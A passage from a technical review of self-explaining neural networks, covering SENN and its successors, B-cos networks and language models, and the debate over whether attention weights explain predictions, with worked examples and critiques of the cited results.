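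Human labels for the concepts therefore do not solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues found that concepts were easier to attack when the network learned them together with the final prediction than when it learned them first and then left them fixed. SENN also learns its concepts together with the prediction, so it may share this weakness, but the experiments covered only bottleneck models. To reduce the weakness, they trained the concepts alone for the first half of training and then the whole network, and included attacked images in the training data. They report that this made the concepts more robust on all three datasets.

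### A student re-implementation

In the blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the students Elbaghdadi, Hussain, Hoenes and Bardarov describe rebuilding SENN from the 2018 paper. They matched its accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, but stronger stability penalties reduced accuracy significantly more than in the original experiments. They had the most trouble with the explanations. They struggled to find examples whose explanations made sense, and the ones they found were not representative of the rest.

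They also point out that it is arbitrary to illustrate a concept with the images where its value is highest. Images where its value is lowest would serve equally well, and might lead a reader to interpret the concept differently.

This was a course project, and the blog post gives neither the size of the accuracy loss nor a systematic rating of the explanations. Four students judged whether an explanation "makes sense". They thought it too harsh to call the original results invalid and asked for more experiments. The accuracy result seems fairly reliable, since an independent implementation reached the same figures. The steeper loss of accuracy under the penalty could come from differences in settings. The finding about explanations is best taken as a warning against judging SENN by a few published examples. It requires little trust in the students' technical work, because anyone can train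 a SENN and look at explanations chosen at random.

The students rebuilt the network partly because an existing public implementation seemed to contain a major bug, which they do not describe. Zheng and colleagues used code that Alvarez-Melis had shared with them. If it was the same code, the bug could also have affected their attack, but not the PrototypeDL result or the argument about the stability measure.

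### Comparing learned concepts with human ones

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) checks the concepts more systematically, using a post-hoc method. A user supplies images that contain a concept, such as a loop, and images that do not. The method locates both groups in a network's internal representation and gives each new image a score, which is high if the image lies mainly among the examples with the concept.

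Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a SENN with five concepts on MNIST and compared it with four human concepts. For each pair they calculated the correlation, across the test images, between the SENN concept's relevance score and the score for the human concept:

| SENN concept | Loop | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
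| 3 | −0.47 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.63 | 0.07 |

They matched SENN's concept 2 with vertical lines, concept 3 with horizontal lines and concept 5 with loops, and concluded that their own four concepts did not cover SENN's concepts 1 and 4 well. This is a better result for SENN than the students' experience suggests, since three of its five concepts match something with a simple name. But the matches are loose. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half of the variation, and concept 5 is more strongly related to the absence of horizontal lines than to the presence of loops.

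The correlations in the table may also have nothing to do with strokes. Crabbé and van der Schaar assigned the human concepts to whole digits, so every 1, 4 and 7 is labelled as having a vertical line and every other digit as having curvature. The two concepts are exact opposites, which explains why concept 2 has correlations of 0.71 and −0.69 with them. A relevance score that merely separated 1s, 4s and 7s from the other digits would produce the same pattern. Because the comparison uses relevance scores and not the concept values h(x), it cannot distinguish a SENN that detects vertical lines from one whose relevance network recognises the digits and adjusts the weights accordingly. Labelling individual images, for example by marking which 7s have a crossbar, would make the test stricter.

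### Attempts to repair the concepts

Most of SENN's successors try to improve the concepts. The students' version, DiSENN, replaces the concept encoder with a β-VAE, an autoencoder that maps each image to a probability distribution and whose training encourages the dimensions of the code to be independent. To present a concept, DiSENN varies one dimension while holding the others fixed and decodes the results, so the reader might see a digit widen or tilt. This conveys more than a few extreme examples do, but the students still found overlapping concepts, including two in their explanation of a 7.

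Another blog post, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, starts from the same weakness that Zheng and colleagues attacked and argues that the concept encoder should be stable for similar inputs of the same class. Its model, VaeSENN, has two stages. The first autoencoder's decoder receives the correct label, so the code only needs to capture what the label leaves out, such as the slant of the handwriting. The second autoencoder receives this style code and learns the concepts, which only need to capture the remaining information.

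VaeSENN had about the same accuracy as SENN on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Plots of 4,000 concept vectors looked smoother, and when random noise was added to the concepts, its decoder still produced recognisable digits more often than SENN's did. The post found no clear improvement in how distinct the concepts were. The noise test also checks the wrong direction for stability, since it changes the concepts and looks at the resulting images, while the attack by Zheng and colleagues changes the image and looks at the resulting concepts. A smooth decoder doesn't guarantee that the encoder will resist such an attack. And if the concepts hold only what distinguishes the classes, they may be close to class labels themselves, which would explain little.

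The original penalty is hard to compute for larger images because it requires the derivative of every concept with respect to every pixel. Sawada and Nakamura first built a modified version, M-SENN, that calculates the penalty on an object detector's features instead of on the pixels. This saves a great deal of computation but weakens the guarantee. A penalty of exactly zero on the features would also be zero on the pixels, but a small non-zero penalty may not stay small, because the chain rule multiplies the mismatch by the detector's sensitivity to pixel changes.

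*C-SENN* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) then added contrastive learning. One new loss term makes the concept values of images with the same label more similar, and another reduces the correlation between concepts. The network also trains on copies of the images in which white noise covers everything except the detected objects, so that the concepts concentrate on objects. The test task was to decide from photographs taken from cars whether the car can drive forward, stop, turn right or turn left. The original SENN could not run on this dataset. C-SENN's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.618, compared with 0.539 for M-SENN, 0.610 for a bottleneck model trained on human concept labels, and 0.367 for a network without explicit concepts.

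C-SENN learned 21 concepts that were largely distinct from each other but correlated little with the 21 concepts that human annotators had labelled, such as a green light or good visibility. One learned concept seemed to respond to the right-hand side of objects and another to their base. Sawada and Nakamura see this as a chance to discover new insights. But a driver or accident investigator who needs to understand a decision would find such concepts hard to use, even if they improve accuracy.

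Their evidence for what each concept means comes from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that highlights the image regions affecting a chosen part of a network. The built-in explanation gives each concept's exact contribution, but understanding the concept requires a second explanation, which has the usual uncertainties of post-hoc methods.

*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) goes further and drops the relevance network. Its relevance scores are constants, each either zero or a positive or negative value of one fixed size. Each class uses about five features from a shared set of 50. Training starts with an ordinary image classifier, selects the 50 features, and calculates a sparse final layer. It then rounds the weights to the three permitted values, retrains the features to suit them, and repeats the last steps several times.

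This removes several of the problems described so far. The relevance scores cannot secretly encode the class because they do not depend on the input. The output is exactly linear in the features, so a reader can predict the effect of changing one feature by any amount while the others stay fixed. The explanation for a class is also the same for every image, which addresses the complaint by SENN's reviewer that people want to compare an input with the rest of the data. The restriction lowers accuracy surprisingly little. With the same underlying architecture, Q-SENN reached 74.3% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the unrestricted network. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, it reached 85.9%, compared with 86.7%.

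Q-SENN's most impressive result is on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species has a typical background in the training images but not in the test images. The unrestricted network's accuracy fell to 39.4% because it had learned to rely on backgrounds, while Q-SENN reached 67.3%. Norrenbrock and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Q-SENN's repeated selection of features, which tends to discard connections that depend on misleading correlations. A constraint intended to improve the explanation therefore also made the model rely less on misleading features.

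The meaning of the features is less certain. Norrenbrock and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to name each feature automatically. To check the names, they used the human labels in CUB to rank all its bird attributes by how well they matched each feature. CLIP's first choice ranked 43rd on average, compared with about 157th for a random choice. This is much better than chance, but many features would still get a name that is far from the best one available. CLIP did much better at choosing among attributes of the same type, such as different wing colours, where its choice ranked 2.7 on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues say that experiments with people are still necessary to measure how understandable the model is.

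Q-SENN's constant weights give it the same formal stability as PrototypeDL, since the penalty and the local stability measure are both zero. They also give it no more protection than PrototypeDL had against changes in the features. The stability of Q-SENN's explanations therefore depends entirely on the feature extractor, which at least makes the problem easier to see. TravelingBirds tests resistance to misleading backgrounds, not resistance to small changes designed to alter the features while preserving the label.

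### Stable explanations for wrong predictions

Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) found the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues had found. In *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, they used a SENN with eight concepts to classify firmware, the built-in software of connected devices, as harmless software, malware or "hackware", a category for security tools that an attacker could also use. The network's input was a small greyscale image made from the first 1,024 bytes of each program. They tried to change the predicted label by attacking the network, and compared the explanations before and after an attack by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional to each other.

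The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 99.38%. The table shows the results when each byte could change by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. FGSM takes a single step, while MI-FGSM is iterative like PGD but also takes account of the direction of earlier steps. For comparison, Georgiades and colleagues attacked an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) of almost the same size.

| Attack | SENN accuracy | Similarity of SENN concepts | Similarity of SENN explanations | CNN accuracy | Similarity of CNN features |
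|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10.4% | 0.986 | 0.973 | 64.8% | 0.990 |
| PGD | 3.1% | 0.978 | 0.957 | 46.0% | 0.990 |
| MI-FGSM | 3.1% | 0.976 | 0.953 | 44.4% | 0.990 |

The explanations stayed almost the same while nearly all the predictions became wrong. The CNN's internal features were just as stable and its predictions remained much more accurate, so this stability cannot be attributed to SENN's design. The study also does not test the stability penalty, because Georgiades and colleagues set its weight to zero and trained the network only to classify correctly.

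They interpret the result as a separation between stable concepts and a vulnerable step that combines them, but that step in a SENN is a fixed sum of products, so the output can change only if the concepts or the relevance scores change. The changes were too small to affect cosine similarity much. When large contributions nearly cancel, a small change in them can reverse the decision while the explanation looks almost the same. For example, in a two-class network that decides by the sign of its total, contributions of 10 and −9.8 give 0.2, while contributions of 9.8 and −10 give −0.2. The two explanations have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 but lead to opposite decisions.

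A similarity of 0.957 is also hard to judge without knowing how similar the explanations of two unrelated files would be. Their similarity could be high too, because 97.91% of the files are harmless and most of them may get much the same explanation. The imbalance affects the other results as well. When Georgiades and colleagues removed the concept with the largest contribution, accuracy fell to 7.92%, which confirms that the network relies heavily on one concept for each file. When they kept only that concept, accuracy was 98.20%, barely better than the 97.91% from calling every file harmless. The test also has the same weakness as the original SENN removal test, because it deletes terms from the final sum and leaves the bytes unchanged.

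The results depend as much on what is compared as on the measure. Georgiades and colleagues also translated SENN's explanations into maps over the 1,024 bytes, by multiplying each contribution by the sensitivity of its concept to each byte. Under the single-step attack, these maps were only moderately stable. Maps from two post-hoc methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, were more stable, while Grad-CAM's were consistently unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had found SENN far more stable than post-hoc methods, but they used the stability penalty and a different measure, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the later result means that built-in explanations are not automatically more stable than post-hoc ones.

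The study covers one dataset and one training run, and the altered images may not correspond to working programs. Its basic finding is still consistent with that of Zheng and colleagues. One attack was designed to change the concepts and the other to change the label, and each did so with little effect on the quantity it did not target. If the explanation and the prediction both stay the same, the model may be relying on the same evidence, but a stable explanation is a defect when the prediction changes, because it does not show what changed the decision.

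## B-cos networks and explanations that sum exactly to the output

SENN computes its relevance scores in a separate network, which the explanation does not describe. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, did away with the separate network. In their design, every layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. The product of these matrices, W(x), takes the input directly to the output:

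f(x) = W(x)x

Each row of W(x) corresponds to one class. Multiplying each entry in the row by the matching input value, then adding the colour channels together, gives a contribution map with one number per pixel. These numbers sum exactly to the logit, the class score that the network turns into a probability. The explanation therefore covers the whole computation from pixels to logit.

### From CoDA-Nets to the B-cos unit

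An ordinary ReLU network, whose units set negative values to zero, also multiplies each input by its own matrix, but it then adds an offset from its bias terms. Its contribution maps are noisy, and Böhle and colleagues argue that the matrix depends on the input too non-linearly for the contributions to represent what the network has learned. They also wanted W(x) to resemble patterns in the input.

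Their first design, the CoDA-Net, consists of units that compute a new weight vector for every input:

w(x) = g(ABx + b), with output w(x)ᵀx

A, B and b are trainable, and g rescales the vector so that its length is at most 1. The output therefore cannot exceed the length of x, and it approaches that limit only if w(x) points in the same direction as x. The matrix AB has low rank, so a unit can align with only a few patterns. When Böhle and colleagues trained a rank-3 unit to maximise its output on noisy copies of three handwritten digits, AB came to encode the three digits without the noise.

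A CoDA-Net reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 78.5% for SENN and 93.0% for a standard ResNet-56. But CoDA-Nets trained too slowly for Böhle and colleagues to get results on the full ImageNet dataset. A longer paper, *Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021), scaled to ImageNet by combining CoDA-Nets with conventional networks, and explained the output by contributions from intermediate layers.

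*B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) simplified the unit. Each unit has one learned weight vector ŵ of length 1 and computes

B-cos(x) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. A larger B shrinks the output for inputs that point away from ŵ. The unit still multiplies x by a weight vector that depends on x, namely |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) · ŵ, so a stack of such layers again collapses into a single matrix W(x).

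For x = (3, 4), ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, the length of x is 5, ŵᵀx is 3, and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. The output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The effective weights are (0.6, 0) and the contributions are (1.8, 0).

### Why the weights come to resemble the input

Since ŵ has length 1, the size of the output is the length of x times |cos(x, ŵ)|^B. The unit above produced 1.8, but it would have produced 5 if ŵ had pointed along x. With the same ŵ and B = 1, it would have produced 3, so a higher B reduces the output more when x and ŵ are poorly aligned.

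Böhle and colleagues make use of this limit in training, with a loss that treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question and keeps rewarding a higher logit for the correct class. The network can raise that logit only if the units in all its layers align with their inputs, which favors aligning with patterns that distinguish the class. In a two-dimensional example, they kept one class in place and changed the other. The best weight vector for a linear classifier changed a great deal, because it describes the boundary between the classes. With a high B, the best vector stayed the same and pointed at the unchanged class.

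The limit seems to matter less in later networks. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that many modern networks rescale each layer's output with a normalisation step, which cancels the effect of fixing the length of ŵ. They dropped the fixed length and still got good explanations, so the exponent B is probably the main reason the explanations are good.

Aligned weights can still give a puzzling explanation. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that some networks drew strong positive evidence for every class from the edges of the image, then used the object to subtract evidence from the wrong classes. The maps were correct, but they highlighted the edges in every picture. Changing the training targets for the wrong classes from 0 to a small positive number moved the positive evidence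 back to the objects, so the architecture alone does not determine which kind of map a network produces.

### An exact contribution is not a causal effect

In the worked unit, the explanation assigns x₂ a contribution of zero, yet reducing x₂ from 4 to 0 raises the output from 1.8 to 3, because x then points exactly along ŵ. For positive x₁ the unit computes x₁²/√(x₁² + x₂²), so a larger x₂ lowers the output by turning x away from ŵ. The gradient at (3, 4) is (0.984, −0.288), so even a small increase in x₂ lowers the output.

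| Input | Value | Contribution | Slope × value | Drop in output when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1.8 | 2.952 | 1.8 |
| x₂ | 4 | 0 | −1.152 | −1.2 |
| Sum | | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The contributions show how much each input adds while the effective weights stay at (0.6, 0). Setting x₂ to zero changes those weights to (1, 0), which accounts for the whole 1.2 rise in the output. SENN's contributions also leave out the effect of changes in the weights. Its loss includes a stability penalty meant to reduce that effect, but the B-cos loss has no such term.

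*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that separates the two ideas. Relevance scores must predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs. Neither condition depends on whether the scores sum exactly to the output. If the intervention sets an input to zero, the contribution of x₁ predicts its effect perfectly, but that of x₂ is off by 1.2.

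The contribution map is still correct. If the unit detects beaks, x₂ could stand for the clutter around a beak, and a map that gives the clutter zero correctly shows that it isn't part of the evidence for a beak. But the map would mislead someone who wanted to know whether removing the clutter would change the result, which people contesting a decision often want to know.

### Many decompositions are exact

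Consider f(x) = x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), where the output is 6. The weights (x₂, 0) give contributions of 6 and 0, the weights (0, x₁) give 0 and 6, and the weights (x₂/2, x₁/2) give 3 and 3. All three satisfy f(x) = W(x)x at every point, but they divide the output differently between the two inputs, although setting either input to zero removes the whole output.

Adding any vector perpendicular to x to a row of W(x) leaves the output unchanged. In the worked unit, adding 0.096 × (4, −3) to the effective weights (0.6, 0) gives the gradient, (0.984, −0.288). This is why the slopes multiplied by the input values also sum to 1.8 in the table. A whole network of plain B-cos layers is homogeneous of degree one, so its gradient multiplied by the input also sums to the output. Such a network therefore has at least two natural explanations that sum exactly to its output, one of which is "input ×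 gradient", a standard post-hoc method.

The designers reply that the architecture singles out one of these decompositions. The contribution map follows the multiplications that the network carries out, in which the cosine factor scales the learned weights. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026), which extends the design to graphs, argues that ReLU networks allow a similar exact rewriting but their weights do not generally align with anything. Alignment is meant to give the B-cos decomposition content "beyond formal exactness".

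The reply is convincing for a plain B-cos network, at least as a reason to expect readable maps, but it weakens as the architecture gets more complicated. Normalisation layers divide by the spread of their inputs, and Böhle and colleagues count the divisor as part of the weights. They do the same with attention, which takes weighted averages over parts of an image or text. If an image patch changes those averages by drawing attention away from other patches, the explanation doesn't count that effect as part of the patch's contribution. Arya and colleagues split GELU, a common activation function, into its input and a factor that they "interpret" as a weight. These conventions are reasonable, but other splits would be equally exact.

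In some B-cos networks, the pixel contributions do not sum exactly to the output. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, add a learned vector to each patch to mark its position, and the map over pixels omits what those vectors contribute. Bias terms cause the same problem. In small ResNets with biases, Böhle and colleagues found that for some kinds of normalisation the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two leading classes, so they removed all biases from their convolutional B-cos networks.

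### Testing the maps on images

If several decompositions are exact, only tests can show which is more useful, and the answer can depend on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes faithfulness measures by which comparisons they make, how they assess each one, and how they combine the results. It shows that measures that differ in these ways can rank explanations differently.

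Böhle and colleagues rely mainly on the grid pointing game. They arrange nine images of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid, generate an explanation for each class in turn, and measure what share of the positive contributions falls on that class's image. A random explanation scores 1/9, or about 11%, and a perfect one scores 100%. For each network, they built 500 grids from the images it classified correctly and most confidently.

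In the 2023 experiments, eleven convolutional B-cos networks with standard training scored between 85.6% and 93.4%. The post-hoc method Integrated Gradients scored 26 to 49 percentage points lower on the same networks, and 63 to 69 points lower on their conventional counterparts. Vision transformers scored between 69.8% and 87.4% on 2 × 2 grids, where chance is 25%. The 2022 results support the designers' choice of the contribution map over input × gradient, which sums to the output just as exactly for those networks but placed less of its positive score on the right image.

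Localisation also depends on the exponent B. On CIFAR-10, it improved as B rose from 1 to 2.5, while accuracy peaked at 93.8% for B = 1.25 and fell to 92.4% for B = 2.5. All these networks, including the one with B = 1, had no biases, so exactness alone did not produce good localisation.

The grid test measures only whether evidence for a goldfinch comes from the goldfinch picture, and a map that coloured that picture uniformly would score 100%. It ignores negative contributions, so it cannot penalise a map for giving zero to an input that suppresses the output, as x₂ does. It also assumes that the network classifies each picture in the grid much as it would on its own. That is plausible for convolutional networks, which process small regions locally. For transformers, Böhle and colleagues had to slide the network across the grid in overlapping windows to make the assumption roughly true.

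Pixel removal is closer to a causal test. For CoDA-Nets, Böhle and colleagues deleted pixels from least to most important, as ranked by the map, and tracked the class probability. If the ranking is good, the probability should stay level or rise at first, because the first pixels removed matter little or count against the class. They preferred this order because starting with the highest-ranked pixels damages the most important regions and may make the results less stable. The CoDA maps did well on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and Böhle and colleagues report that the maps also did well in the reverse order. But the least-important-first test treats a rise in probability as a success. Deleting an input like x₂ early would raise the output and improve the map's result, even though the map had given x₂ no role.

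B-cos networks are best known for their colour pictures, which show the weights W(x) rather than the contributions that sum to the output. To make these pictures, Böhle and colleagues keep only pixels with a positive total contribution, rescale the colours, and make pixels with larger weights more opaque. The results often closely resemble the object, which makes them plausible as explanations. Checking that the contributions sum exactly to the output requires the contribution map, including its negative values.

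### Accuracy and the conversion of trained networks

Early B-cos networks lost little accuracy. On ImageNet in 2022, the B-cos versions of four standard networks ranged from 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the originals to 1.9 points less accurate, though they took up to 60% more time to train and run. In 2023, with longer training, a B-cos ResNet-152 reached 80.2%, 2.1 points below the conventional network, but a B-cos version of the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny was 5 points below its conventional counterpart.

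Arya and colleagues then showed that a B-cos network doesn't have to be trained from scratch. They take a trained network, remove its biases, set B to 2 and continue training. Averaged over twelve architectures, the converted networks were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and reached the same accuracy as them 5.2 times faster. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, for six of the architectures. These results are for networks of that period, and we can infer little from them about the drawbacks of applying B-cos to the best current image models.

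| Network | Conventional | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, improved training | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ViT-Ti (small transformer) | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| ViT-L (large transformer) | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

Five of the twelve converted networks beat the conventional originals. The comparison somewhat favors the converted networks, because the originals did not get the extra training. The improved ResNet-50 lost 3.6 points, which suggests that the loss is larger when the original network is already well trained.

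Conversion also made it easier to isolate what makes the maps localise well. A conventional ResNet-18 scored 21.4% on the grid test. With B = 2 and the biases left in place, it scored 47.2%. Removing the biases raised the score to 87.6% at almost the same accuracy. Making the explanation sum exactly to the output therefore seems to help localisation a great deal once the weights are encouraged to align with the input.

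Arya and colleagues converted CLIP, the image-and-caption model, into a B-cos network, and their results show that a sharp map can explain something other than the model's output. CLIP's final image vector is a weighted average of vectors from different places in the image. When they explained the similarity between a caption and that average, the map spread over much of the picture. It became sharp when they explained only the vectors that best matched the caption. They present this as a separate variant that localises better, and it may be useful for finding objects, but the diffuse map is more relevant as an explanation of CLIP's own output.

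### B-cos language models

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to text. They started from BERT and two related language models, removed the biases and the activation functions in the prediction head, switched to B-cos layers with B = 1.5, and trained the resulting models directly on a classification task. Each word or part of a word contributes the product of its vector and the effective weights for the predicted class. Accuracy fell by at most about 1% on news topics (AG News) and hate speech (HateXplain), and by 4.21% on film reviews (IMDB).

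Wang and colleagues tested the explanations with the two ERASER scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, masking between 10% and 90% of the words. They also created a text version of the grid test, which joins passages from different classes and measures how much of the positive score for each class falls on its own passage. Attention weights, which do not depend on the class, score 50% on this test. The table compares the B-cos explanations with the best post-hoc method in each case. All figures are percentages for BERT.

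| Test and dataset | B-cos explanation | Best post-hoc method, same B-cos model | Best post-hoc method, conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, AG News | 64.2 | 58.0 | 52.2 |
| Comprehensiveness, IMDB | 75.3 | 70.1 | 58.3 |
| Comprehensiveness, HateXplain | 59.7 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Joined passages, AG News | 87.9 | 79.3 | 84.5 |
| Joined passages, IMDB | 70.3 | 60.0 | 71.3 |
| Joined passages, HateXplain | 77.6 | 65.0 | 67.2 |

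Comparing explanations within the same model is fairer, because a model that reacts more strongly to masked words gives every method a higher comprehensiveness score. The B-cos explanations score better in all six of those comparisons, though LIME comes fairly close on two of the comprehensiveness tests. A post-hoc method on the conventional model did slightly better than B-cos on joined film reviews, so Wang and colleagues are not quite right to describe their explanations as consistently more faithful than post-hoc ones from both models.

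These are the best results so far on whether exact contributions also predict effects, since masking is a real intervention on the input. On average, the predictions of these models depend on the words with the largest contributions. However, the evidence only concerns rankings, so it does not show that a word with twice the contribution has twice the effect, or that a word with no contribution has no effect. The sufficiency scores were negative on all three datasets, meaning the models became more confident when only the top-ranked words remained. Some of the other words must have been lowering the models' confidence, either through negative contributions, which the explanation would show, or in the way x₂ does, which it would not.

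Input × gradient again did worse, scoring between 48.2% and 53.6% on joined passages with the B-cos model, which is about chance. The gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the word vectors. Any real edit to a text is larger, so a low score doesn't mean the gradient is wrong about tiny changes.

### Recent tests and the question of stability

In 2026, Groß and colleagues tested B-cos graph networks on data with a known reason for each label. In one dataset, a molecule's label depends on which of three halogens is attached to a ring and on the positions of the two halogen atoms, so a network has to use both facts to separate all nine classes. They report that the B-cos explanations agreed with the known reasons better than those from two post-hoc methods and one other self-explaining network, though accuracy was slightly lower. Agreement is a weaker test than removal,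 because the benchmark counts all six carbon atoms of the ring as part of the reason, and a network might identify the positions without using all six.

Researchers have studied stability much less. The 2023 paper comes closest to testing it in a figure where Böhle and colleagues shift one image diagonally by up to four pixels and compare the maps of two vision transformers by eye. Both models' maps were generally consistent, and those from the model that began with a few convolutional layers were steadier. The comparison uses a single example, doesn't measure stability, and doesn't test changes chosen to alter the map.

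The formula gives some reason to worry that explanations from the 2022 networks are unstable, because each unit passed on the larger of two B-cos outputs. Suppose B = 2 and the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). At x = (1.01, 1) the first output is larger and the contributions are (0.718, 0). At x = (1, 1.01) the second is larger and they are (0, 0.718). The unit's output is identical, but changing the inputs by about 1% has moved the entire contribution from one input to the other. Most of the 2023 networks no longer choose between two outputs, which removes this particular jump. How quickly W(x) changes in a deep network still needs to be measured, for instance with the attack that Zheng and colleagues used on SENN.

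## Attention weights read as explanations

In a B-cos transformer, the attention weights are one factor in the matrix that maps the input to the output. More often, researchers show attention weights alone, as a heat map over the words of a text. The weights are easy to read because they are never negative and always sum to one. They count as a built-in explanation because the network uses them to make the prediction. In 2019, researchers began disputing whether such heat maps explain anything.

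### Weights and contributions

An attention layer receives one vector for each token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. It gives each token a score sᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The layer then multiplies each token's value vector vᵢ by its weight and adds up the results:

c = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

In a simple two-class text classifier, a final layer multiplies c by a fixed vector θ to get the class score. With a weight of 1, token i would add uᵢ = θᵀvᵢ to the class score, so the class score is f = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ. The weight aᵢ is the token's relevance score, and aᵢuᵢ is its contribution.

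Suppose a text has two tokens, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and pushes of 0.1 and 2.0. Multiplying each weight by its push gives contributions of 0.08 and 0.40, which add up to a score of 0.48. A heat map of the weights makes the first token look four times as important as the second, although the second contributes five times as much. If the second push were −2.0, that token would count against the class, but the heat map would look the same.

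Different weights can also produce the same output. If both tokens have a push of 0.5, the score is 0.5 whether the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.8. In longer texts, this can happen even when the pushes differ. Only two equations constrain the weights, one fixing the score and the other fixing their sum at one, so the weights of a 179-token text can vary in at least 177 independent directions without changing the score.

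Showing contributions instead of weights would correct the first problem, but, as in B-cos networks, contributions still do not predict what happens when somebody deletes a token. Without the first token, softmax gives the second a weight of 1 and the score rises from 0.48 to 2.0, even though the first token's contribution was positive. In general, if the other tokens keep their scores and values, deleting token i lowers the output by

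aᵢ(uᵢ − f) / (1 − aᵢ)

The effect depends on how far the token's push is from the weighted average of all the pushes.

### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance and whether different weights lead to different predictions, as they would expect of a faithful explanation. Their main network was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each token. Attention then takes a weighted average of the hidden states. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about stories and news, and comparing pairs of sentences.

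The first test compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed. The table gives the average Kendall τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Entries with two figures give one for each predicted class. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging.

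| Dataset | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | Simple network, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI stories, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

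Kendall τ counts the order of irrelevant words as much as that of important ones, a weakness that Jain and Wallace acknowledge. But this noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and those two generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. The simple network's higher figures suggest that the LSTM causes the low agreement. Every word can influence each of the LSTM's hidden states, so a weight on a hidden state is not a weight on one word alone.

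In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained network and kept everything else fixed, including the hidden states. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave effectively the same output, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed that output by only 0.006.

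They then searched every dataset for the attention weights that differed most from the original weights while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The divergence was often close to the maximum. The clearest exception was the diabetes task, where a few words are almost enough to predict a positive diagnosis, and moving weight away from them changed the prediction.

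### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's first test but rejected the second. The parameters that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed these parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single network would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

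Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using LSTMs on six classification datasets. The simplest was to train the network with equal attention weights for all tokens. On two news datasets the F1 score hardly changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

Next they trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention normally varies. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the weights were surprisingly similar across networks. For negative cases in the diabetes data, changing the starting point alone made the weights vary widely, which makes the large differences Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

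The third test looked for a whole network with different attention. A new network learned to imitate the original's outputs while moving its attention weights away from the original's. Its loss for each text was

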